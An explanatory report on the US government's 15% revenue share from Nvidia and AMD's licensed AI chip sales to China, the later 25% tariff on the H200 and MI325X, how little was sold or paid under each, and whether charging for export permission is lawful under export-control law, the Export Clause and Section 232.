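# The US Government's Share of Nvidia and AMD Chip Sales to China

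## What did Nvidia and AMD agree to in August 2025?

In August 2025 the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling two artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In return the government granted the export licenses the companies needed to ship the chips. Neither side has published a contract, and no regulation sets out the arrangement. The public knows about it from press reports, President Donald Trump's remarks to reporters and the companies' disclosures to investors.

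### AI chips and export licenses

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Data centers link thousands of them for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful of these chips to China. According to the Associated Press' *We negotiated a little deal* (2025), supporters argue that the restrictions slow China down enough for US companies to keep their lead. Opponents say the rules have loopholes and may push Chinese firms to innovate.

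The restrictions work through export licenses, which are government permissions to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses them, normally after a review with other agencies. BIS also administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine which products need a license and for which destinations. A license can carry conditions. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed with the US securities regulator on August 27, describes conditions that limit how foreign firms may build large clusters of its chips and rent them out as a service.

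The rules for AI chips are based on technical measurements, including total processing performance, "performance density" (roughly, processing performance for a given area of chip), memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory), and interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips). Exporters need a license to sell chips above the limits to China, or to a buyer elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China.

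Manufacturers can design chips to stay within such limits. The 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company offered Chinese customers reduced versions called the A800 and H800. In 2023 the government tightened the thresholds, which restricted those as well. Nvidia followed with the H20, which it described to investors as designed primarily for the China market (Nvidia, 2025). *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) called the H20 the company's latest attempt at a processor that complied with US law. AMD's counterpart was the MI308. In August 2025 Gordon still rated the H20, despite its reduced performance, ahead of anything Chinese companies could produce, though Huawei and others were catching up.

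### From the April license requirement to the August bargain

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 had stayed under the earlier limits on processing power, but the new requirement was based on bandwidth. The government sent "is-informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. In such a letter, BIS tells a company that a particular product needs a license, without first issuing a general rule. AMD's letter covered the MI308.

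Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips earlier in the same quarter and could not ship a further $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge, an accounting loss on unsold stock and supplies it had already committed to buy. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. AMD had a smaller business in China. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), filed that November, AMD reported about $800 million in inventory and related charges. It reversed about $360 million of this in the fourth quarter, leaving a net charge of about $440 million for the year.

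A 15% payment looks small compared with these figures. If Nvidia had recovered all $8 billion of quarterly sales on those terms, it would have owed the government $1.2 billion and kept $6.8 billion.

The administration reversed course in July, when Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the decision was linked to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, for which American manufacturers depend heavily on Chinese supply. The explanation officials gave at the time did not involve money. The administration had therefore bargained with Beijing over the H20 before it made a deal with Nvidia over the chip. Export Compliance Daily described the link to the trade agreement as a rare instance of the United States bringing national security restrictions into trade talks.

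After approval in principle, the companies still needed licenses. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government's review began in late July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on August 6, and the Commerce Department began to issue H20 licenses on August 8. The Financial Times reported the licensing first, then reported the 15% payment on August 10. Lowenkron and Sasso confirmed the payment for Bloomberg the same day, citing an anonymous source, in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025).

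Trump himself linked the licenses to the payments at a press conference on Monday, August 11. By his account, Huang asked for permission to sell the H20 in China, and Trump answered, "I want you to pay us as a country something," because he was giving Nvidia a "release" from the export restrictions. He said he first asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang bargained him down to 15%. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had the same thing under another name. He expected Huang to return to discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time, and said he might allow sales of a reduced version to China.

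This account of the meeting, the opening demand of 20% and the compromise covers only Huang and the H20. Neither Trump nor AMD described a separate negotiation over the MI308, and AMD did not answer reporters' questions that week. Nvidia said in a statement that it follows the rules the government sets and had not shipped an H20 to China for months, but it neither confirmed nor denied the payment.

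### Which terms are known

The two chips covered, the rate, and the revenue to which it applies are reasonably firm. An unnamed US official told Export Compliance Daily that each company would pay 15% of total revenue from exports of the chips to China. The companies' later filings narrow this slightly to revenue from licensed sales. The arrangement does not cover H20 chips sold elsewhere. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China that needed no license, and the government had no claim on that money.

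Because the payment is a share of revenue rather than profit, it does not shrink when costs rise, and it is due even on a sale that makes a loss. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products that quarter, meaning the part of revenue left after the direct cost of making them, was 72.4%. At that margin, 15% of revenue is about 21% of gross profit. On a chip with a 50% margin, it would be 30%. Nvidia has not disclosed its margin on licensed H20 sales, so the share of gross profit taken from those sales is unknown. Revenue is also simpler for the government to check, because it needs to know only what the chips sold for, not how the company allocated its costs.

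On August 27, Kress told investors that Nvidia could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20 chips in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. The government's share would have been between $300 million and $750 million. Nvidia left these sales out of its official forecast.

Many other terms that a tax law or a commercial contract would settle remain unpublished. Nobody has said whether the companies should pay by shipment, quarter or year, which government account should receive the money, or what happens if a company fails to pay. It is also unclear how long the obligation lasts and how to count revenue when a chip ships as part of a larger system that includes networking equipment and software.

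Two reports about AMD from December 2025 hint at when payment would be due. Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025) gave no schedule but reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a conference the company had licenses for some MI308 chips and was prepared to pay if it shipped them. MLex's news summary, *AMD CEO meets China's ambassador after winning US approval* (2025), said the payment would be made "upon delivery". Both reports tie payment to shipments, so a company would owe nothing on a license it never used.

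If a company didn't pay, the government's most obvious response would be to withhold its next license. Nvidia warned investors that licenses may be temporary and that the government can change the export rules at any time. A company that hoped to keep selling in China would therefore have had a strong reason to pay even without a written penalty.

### How much was in writing

BIS, the agency in charge of licensing, appears to have had little part in the deal. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not explicitly list the payment as a condition. A BIS official, possibly the same one, also said that some of the bureau's career staff, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the media. Both accounts are anonymous and come from one trade publication, but they are consistent with everything the companies have since disclosed. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export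 licensing as an assistant secretary under President Joe Biden, said that as far as she knew, nothing like it had happened before. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser who had moved to an exporters' trade association, could not tell whether the payment was part of the licensing process that the April letters had begun, or how the usual review by several agencies would apply.

If the payment is a condition of the export license, a company that doesn't pay breaks export control law and risks penalties. It is unclear what a company would risk, beyond the president's displeasure, by breaking an oral understanding with him. Whether the payment is part of the license also matters to the legal objections, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the licensing system, forbids fees for license applications.

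Nvidia described the arrangement much more guardedly than Trump had at his press conference a little over two weeks earlier. In its August 27 filing, Nvidia told investors that the government had granted licenses for certain H20 products and certain customers in China, but that it had not yet shipped anything under them. Officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% of the revenue, but had not published a regulation codifying such a requirement. Nvidia did not write that it had agreed to anything. It treated a demand for the money as a future possibility, and warned that any such request "may subject us to litigation, increase our costs, and harm our competitive position". It added that rivals outside such arrangements would benefit. On the earnings call that day, Kress described the expectation in almost the same words. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent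 was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

The filing does not seem to deny that there was a deal. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in securities filings, so lawyers draft them with care. A company that might later contest the payment, or be sued by shareholders for making it, had good reason not to call it a binding obligation. Trump had the opposite incentive, to present a finished bargain at a price he had set. The two accounts could both be true if Huang and Trump had reached an oral understanding that was not yet legally binding. Su's statement in December supports this reading for AMD, since she said the company was ready to pay and did not dispute that the money would be due.

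No official text published since then has formalized the arrangement. In its November 2025 filing, AMD described the arrangement for its MI308 chip in nearly the same words Nvidia had used, including the warning about litigation. In August 2026, AMD still referred to an "expectation" that officials had expressed in August 2025, and still reported that the government had published no regulation to establish it. This doesn't rule out a private letter or a signed side agreement, but neither company has disclosed one.

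According to the same AMD filing, the government did put its terms in writing in February 2026, when it granted AMD licenses for a stronger chip, the MI325. Those licenses require every chip to be inspected in the United States before it goes to China. Each chip incurs a 25% import tariff when it enters the United States for inspection.

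## How much was sold and paid, and what replaced the arrangement?

The 15% arrangement brought in little money, if any, because Chinese customers bought very few H20 chips. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors it could ship billions of dollars' worth in the following quarter. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, reported sales of about $50 million. If all those chips went to licensed customers in China, the government's 15% share was about $7.5 million. Kress attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

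### Sales and payments under the 15% arrangement

Beijing was discouraging purchases before the payment became public. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in August officials urged Chinese firms to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors. *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (Cherney, Nellis and Pan) reported that new data center projects that had received state funds were to use only Chinese AI chips.

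Chip sales to China required more than a US export license. AMD told investors in its May 2026 quarterly filing that sales of the MI308 in China also depended on customer demand and China's import rules.

AMD sold far more under the arrangement than Nvidia. It began shipping the MI308 at the end of its 2025 fiscal year, which closed on December 27, and reported about $390 million of sales to China for the fourth quarter. It forecast about $100 million for the next quarter, less than 2% of the revenue its data center business later reported for that quarter.

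| Company and period | Chip | Sales to China | 15% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August to October 2025, forecast | H20 | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |
| Nvidia, August to October 2025, actual | H20 | about $50 million | $7.5 million |
| AMD, fourth quarter of 2025, actual | MI308 | about $390 million | $58.5 million |
| AMD, first quarter of 2026, forecast | MI308 | about $100 million | $15 million |

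The last three rows add up to $81 million over about eight months, roughly one-fourth of the low end of what Nvidia alone might have owed for one quarter. These figures are calculations of what the companies would have owed, and there is no public record that either company paid.

AMD shipped the chips within weeks of Su saying it was ready to pay. Yet in May 2026 AMD still treated "any request" for a share of the revenue as a future risk, which suggests that it had not already received and paid a bill.

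The filing doesn't settle the matter, because the sums are small for a company of AMD's size. AMD's balance sheet for the end of December 2025 listed $957 million of "other accrued expenses and liabilities" without a detailed breakdown, and that total could include a $58.5 million debt to the government. AMD could have set the money aside, or even paid it, without disclosing it separately. The wording of the May filing makes it more likely that the government had not formally asked for the money.

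### How the 25% arrangement works

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. The H200, a Hopper-generation chip, is considerably more powerful than the H20. The arrangement was similar to the August deal but had a higher rate, and this time the government put the terms into published rules.

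On January 13, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing policy for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Until then, BIS had normally refused such applications under a presumption of denial. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would instead review them case by case, provided that applicants met certain security requirements.

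Chinese customers must have export compliance procedures, including screening of their own customers, and cannot use the chips for military purposes. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reports that China can receive at most 50% of the number of chips sold to American customers, and that Nvidia must certify that there are enough H200s in the United States before it ships any to China.

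A testing requirement makes the tariff possible. An independent laboratory must test the product "in the United States to verify its performance and security", according to a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

Trump signed Proclamation 11,002 the day after BIS issued its rule. The proclamation puts a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced AI chips, including the H200 and the MI325X, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. It exempts chips imported for domestic use, such as in US data centers, research and development, or repairs.

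The tariff depends on the testing requirement. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the requirement Nvidia could ship licensed chips from Asia directly to China without owing the tariff. To satisfy BIS, each chip must first travel to the United States, where the importer owes the tariff on entry. After a laboratory tests the chip, it can leave for China under its export license. An identical chip bound for an American data center is exempt, so the tariff falls largely on chips that enter the country only to be tested and re-exported. Collecting it at import matters legally because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

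The 15% rate applies to revenue from the sale in China, while the 25% tariff applies to customs value, the value declared when the goods enter the United States. The two rates are not directly comparable because customs value can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If customs value were 60% of that price, a 25% tariff would equal 15% of revenue.

The timing of payment also differs. Under the 15% arrangement, a company owed money only on chips it sold. The tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, so an importer can pay it in full even if China later refuses to admit the chip.

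The new arrangement did not formally end the old one. In the May 2026 filing, AMD listed the expected 15% on the MI308 alongside the tariff on the MI325, and mentioned no inspection requirement or tariff for the MI308. The informal 15% terms for the older chips therefore seem to remain in place.

### Approvals without deliveries

Licenses came much faster than sales under the January rule. In late February, the assistant secretary for export enforcement told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China had not received any H200s, according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had been delivered.

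The number of approvals became public in November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records. The records cover Nvidia and AMD from December 2025 through May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, about a quarter.

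The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called a share of over 30% "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the licenses for national security. He referred to chips "sent to China", but the records are of approvals, few of which had led to shipments.

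Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, testified to Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. He said shipments had begun, but the number was "very few".

By then most of the delay was on the Chinese side. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could receive permission to buy limited quantities of chips for training AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved by May. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. That division makes sense for a government trying to build up its own chip industry, because it allows foreign chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest, and keeps the rest of the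 market for local suppliers.

China also gained new ways to pressure the sellers. In its August 2026 filing, AMD described two sets of regulations that China's State Council had issued that year. They expand the authorities' powers to investigate and penalize foreign companies that carry out other countries' export controls in ways China considers harmful. AMD warned that it could face conflicting legal obligations. The January rule could plausibly create such a conflict because it makes US exporters vouch for their Chinese customers' screening procedures, but AMD reported no actual case.

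The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the preceding months and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

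Nvidia's own figures are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000, far too little for an H200.

Market prices give a rough idea of the size of the shortfall. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about 750,000 yuan (over $100,000) per chip. That was an unofficial price during a shortage, about three times the level of a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports a lower price of 437,350 yuan (over $60,000) per card from a university procurement result of October 21. Even the server price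 of a year earlier was around $35,000 per chip, though that includes the rest of the machine and the dealer's margin.

If Nvidia received $25,000 per chip, sales of $2.4 billion would represent 96,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with several companies having obtained 10,000 each. Selling 600,000 chips at that price would have brought in $15 billion, so most of the stockpile can't be part of that quarter's revenue.

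It is unlikely to be part of earlier revenue either. US license requirements treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a large stockpile there in July would contradict Kessler's testimony. Nvidia may still own many of the chips, or may not count them as sold until customers accept delivery. Some could have arrived through resellers. The two anonymous sources may also have overestimated the number.

The answer affects how much tariff the government collected. A 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion would be $600 million, which is within the range once forecast for one quarter's H20 sales. This is only an illustration, because Nvidia has not disclosed the customs value of the chips. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong also passed through the United States, at a customs value of, say, $20,000 each, the tariff on them alone would have been $3 billion.

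### Nvidia stops shipping

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November 2026, and Kress took over on an interim basis. On November 17, in her first earnings call in that role, she said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no such sales. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

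Beijing had been refusing most H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped selling the chips to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The day before the call, the US government had issued new rules against using advanced American chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. Those rules concern computing power outside China, while the licensed H200 sales were shipments to China itself.

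After the House committee released the licensing records two days later, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licenses. It described the approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes".

The announcement did not cover everything Nvidia sells in China. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export limits, so neither the 15% nor the 25% arrangement appears to apply to it. At list price, the orders are worth more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its best-documented quarter, though some of the cards may not be delivered and large customers may pay less than list price.

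AMD has not announced a similar halt. When Reuters asked about the licensing records in November, AMD said only that it complies with US export laws, not whether it had shipped any MI325X chips to China. In May it had not known whether China would allow the chips in. By September AMD was putting more of its effort in China into AI-capable personal computers, systems that run AI outside large data centers, and work with local developers and universities, according to DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026).

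## Is it legal to charge for permission to export?

Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told Congress that the company refused to pay the 15% because the payment had no legal basis. He testified on December 2, 2026, that on the few H20 chips Nvidia had shipped, "we didn't pay any 15 percent" (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, 2026). He was under oath (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). The government therefore never received the roughly $7.5 million that Nvidia would have owed. It is still unknown whether AMD paid anything.

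Teter relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the constitutional ban on export taxes. Outside lawyers had been raising both objections since August 2025. Critics of the 25% tariff also argue that the president used a law about imports to raise money from exports. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments.

### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export license. On a narrow reading, Congress only meant to stop BIS from charging for paperwork, as governments do for passports, so the ban would not cover a share of revenue due after a sale. On a broad reading, "in connection with" covers any payment the government demands in return for approving an application. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis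 by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, found no court decision interpreting the ban.

The government could argue that the 15% payment was never a license term, since a BIS official said the licenses did not list it. But the statute doesn't require a fee to appear in the license, and Trump publicly described the payment as the price of his "release". If the payment has nothing to do with licensing, the government also needs some other law that entitles it to the money, and it has not named one. Thea Kendler, the former export licensing official, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even if these were side deals outside the licensing process.

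The 25% arrangement is easier to defend legally, because the tariff rests on a separate law and the BIS rule does not mention it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the tariff and the licenses do not cover exactly the same chips. It might apply to some chips imported for use in the United States, and would not apply to a chip made in the United States and licensed for China.

Vivian Dong calls this separation "formal, not functional" in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). Dong, a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that the government merely moved collection from the licensing desk to the customs office. No H200 can reach China under the January rule without incurring the tariff.

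Later testimony supports Dong on the facts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on December 1 that Trump first asked for 50% of the H200 proceeds. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang described an arrangement that let Nvidia ship chips in return for payment. That sounds much more like a price for a license than a tariff with a rate based on a study of imports.

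Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, went further after hearing Teter's testimony. According to *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026), he said that Trump "designed a way to get around the Constitution" because Teter had objected to the H20 payment. The passages Gooding quotes confirm that Teter objected, but not that his objection was Trump's motive, so Meeks's explanation remains a political opponent's inference.

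A court would also have to decide whether it could hear the case. ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Dong argues that courts can still stop an agency that violates a clear and specific prohibition, and that the fee ban is one. She notes that the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not cite one. The government would probably respond that judges should not second-guess national security decisions. Dong answers that the dispute concerns only the money, so a judge could decide it without ruling on how powerful a chip China should have.

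### What the Export Clause forbids

The Export Clause of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." It dates from the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where southern states that depended on crops such as cotton strongly opposed export taxes. Unlike the ECRA ban, the clause binds Congress as well as the president, so a new law could not fix a violation.

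Courts have applied the clause to charges on services and documents as well as to charges on the goods themselves.

| Case | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pace v. Burgess* (1876) | Fixed price for a stamp on each package of tobacco meant for export, to prevent fraud | Allowed |
| *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) | Stamp tax on the shipping document for wheat going to Liverpool | Forbidden |
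| *Thames & Mersey v. United States* (1915) | Stamp tax on insurance policies for export voyages | Forbidden |
| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | General income tax on a company that mainly exported goods | Allowed |
| *United States v. IBM* (1996) | 4% tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers, where the policies covered exports | Forbidden |
| *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) | Harbor charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo | Forbidden |
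| *Trafigura v. United States* (2022) | Charge on each barrel of exported crude oil, to pay for oil spill cleanup | Forbidden |

A federal appeals court decided *Trafigura*; the other rulings are from the Supreme Court. Under *Peck*, the government may collect a tax that everyone pays, even if an exporter pays a lot of it. The government may not single out goods for a tax because they are leaving the country, or tax something closely tied to exporting them, such as the insurance on the voyage.

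The Court upheld the tobacco stamp because it was a user fee, a charge that pays for a government service. In *U.S. Shoe*, the government argued that its harbor charge was also a user fee because the money went to maintaining harbors. The Court disagreed because the charge was based on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor. *Trafigura* applied the same test, which considers whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matches the service provided.

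Neither chip charge fits this test well. Suppose BIS reviews two similar applications, one for 100 chips and the other for 10,000 at the same price per chip. The work might be nearly the same, but a 15% share would be 100 times larger on the second. The tariff also rises with the chips' value, and it can't be a payment for government testing, because independent laboratories test the chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff is a user fee. The tariff's 25% rate is also 200 times that of the harbor charge the Court rejected in 1998.

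Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause, told Fortune in August 2025 that he could not see how anyone could call the 15% a user fee. Although the payment lacked the usual form of a tax, he didn't see "what else it could be".

### Chips that never touch American soil

The best defense of the 15% arrangement is that Nvidia's H20s are made in Taiwan and can go directly to China, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised this point in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*. ECRA still applies to the chips because it covers foreign-made products with enough American content. Dong accepts that some cases support limiting the Export Clause to goods shipped from American soil, and says the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question.

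A challenger could reply that an American company is selling a product under an American export license, and that the government should not be able to call the sale an export for one purpose and not for another. The text probably favors the government. ECRA separately covers "reexports", meaning shipments from one foreign country to another, so Congress can control a shipment without treating it as an export from a state. The government would still have to deal with the fee ban, which has no exception for chips made abroad.

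The administration gave up this defense against an Export Clause challenge when it adopted the 25% arrangement. H200s now enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so they are much more plausibly articles exported from a state. The administration needed the chips to enter the country so that it could charge a tariff, which is authorized by statute but requires an import.

The remaining argument for the tariff is that the government collects the money when the chips arrive, and the Constitution allows import duties. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could accept this, especially if the tariff also fell on some chips that stay in the country. But it notes that most of the affected chips would probably never enter the United States without the testing rule. If they enter only to be re-exported, the tariff falls on goods already on their way to a foreign buyer.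 *Thames & Mersey* helps challengers here, because the tax in that case was on insurance, and the Court judged it by its effect on exporting rather than by its label.

### Does it matter that the companies agreed?

In August 2025 both Reinsch and Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, noted that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay. A defender of the arrangement could argue that it was a bargain and not a tax, because taxes are compulsory. The government could have banned the sales entirely, and the companies preferred to sell and pay. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a ban is economically equivalent to an infinite tax, which makes a 15% levy less extreme than a ban. He also said the deal had "the smell of a governmental shakedown", because the threat of a ban made the payment attractive.

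Talley's comparison works better as economics than as law. The Constitution lets Congress ban exports but not tax them. If the power to ban included the power to charge for an exception, the government could avoid the Export Clause by banning any product and then selling permission to export it. The fee ban also restricts what the government may charge, and it makes no exception for applicants who are willing to pay.

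It is also doubtful that Nvidia agreed to the 15%. Trump said in August 2025 that Huang had bargained him down from 20%. Teter testified that Trump was "casting around" and asking what would happen at rates of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that Huang's role was to explain the effect on the business. Teter has an obvious interest in saying the company followed the law, but his account fits Nvidia's 2025 filing, in which the company never acknowledged an agreement. The case for consent is stronger for AMD, whose chief executive said publicly that the company was prepared to pay.

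The 25% is a tariff, so the defense that the payment is voluntary fails for a different reason. Although Huang's testimony shows that he negotiated the rate, an importer owes a tariff by law whether or not it agreed to the rate, so the government can hardly call the payment voluntary.

### Can Section 232 support the tariff?

Only Congress can impose taxes, although it can authorize the president to set certain tariffs. It has passed no such law for the 15% arrangement. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished between fees for specific services, which Congress had allowed agencies to charge, and charges that raise general revenue. Dong argues that the 15% is a charge that raises general revenue, because Trump asked for money for the country and not for the cost of reviewing licenses. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act could not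 authorize the charge on an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan to China, because the chip is never imported into the United States.

The tariff at least has a basis in statute. Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that those imports threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld license fees that President Gerald Ford had put on imported oil to reduce American dependence on it, holding that the power to adjust imports includes charging money. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorize duties.

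The president can clearly impose some tariffs under Section 232, but it is disputed whether this one adjusts imports. The commerce secretary's investigation found that the United States makes too few semiconductors and depends on foreign ones. Yet Trump's proclamation exempts nearly all chips for domestic use, which one would expect a tariff based on that finding to cover, and lets the secretary add more exemptions. Most of the chips still subject to the tariff are leaving the country, so they don't increase American dependence on foreign supply.

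Ford's fees made imported oil more expensive so that the country would import less. The testing rule increases imports by bringing in chips that would otherwise have gone directly from Taiwan to China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the statute allows. The timing may also count against the government, because Trump announced the first revenue share about four months before the secretary's report. That report was still not publicly available in March 2026.

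Supporters can argue that the tariff encourages domestic production, because a manufacturer could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. They can also point out that courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, makes it less certain that they will continue to. But the Court said in *Algonquin* that its approval of Ford's fees did not mean the president could take any action with even a remote effect on imports. A judge could use that limit as a starting point for striking down the chip tariff without overruling any precedent.

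### Who could bring a case

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a court can remedy. A company that pays the tariff has such an injury, but it also has a strong reason not to sue. If it won, the government could refuse its next license, and the company would lose all of its China revenue, most of which it now keeps.

Importers without this problem have sued quickly. The toymaker Learning Resources, which won its case in February, was among the small businesses that challenged Trump's newest tariffs in July, according to Axios' *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge* (2026). In August, 25 states sued over tariffs on dozens of trading partners, according to JURIST's *Multistate coalition files lawsuit in CIT challenging Trump administration global tariffs* (2026).

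Nvidia's incentives may have changed in November, when it stopped shipping H200s to China. It now has less revenue to lose and possibly hundreds of millions of dollars in past tariffs to recover. But it still needs the goodwill of the officials who write the export rules for the rest of its products.

The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain who else would have standing. Dong is much more confident and names many candidates, among them:

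- Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which face new competition from licensed American chips
- cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle, whose Chinese customers might buy chips instead of renting computing power
- AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips
- American buyers of Nvidia chips, who may wait longer or pay more because of Chinese demand
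- states that tax Nvidia's profits

Most of these plaintiffs would complain about the licenses, not the charge. Dong connects the two by arguing that Trump would not have granted the licenses without the money. That is debatable for the H20, because the administration had agreed to let sales resume weeks before anyone reported a payment. Huang's testimony makes the connection much stronger for the H200.

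Even then, winning might not help a competitor. If a court struck down only the charge, Huawei would still have to compete with Nvidia's chips, which would no longer be subject to the tariff. A competitor would have to persuade the court to cancel the licenses as well, or show that the government would withdraw them once it could no longer collect. The competitor would also need to show a present or imminent injury, which is harder now that Nvidia has stopped shipping.

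The states have a different theory, since the charge itself would injure them. Dong gives the usual formula for state corporate tax:

State tax = state rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ total sales)

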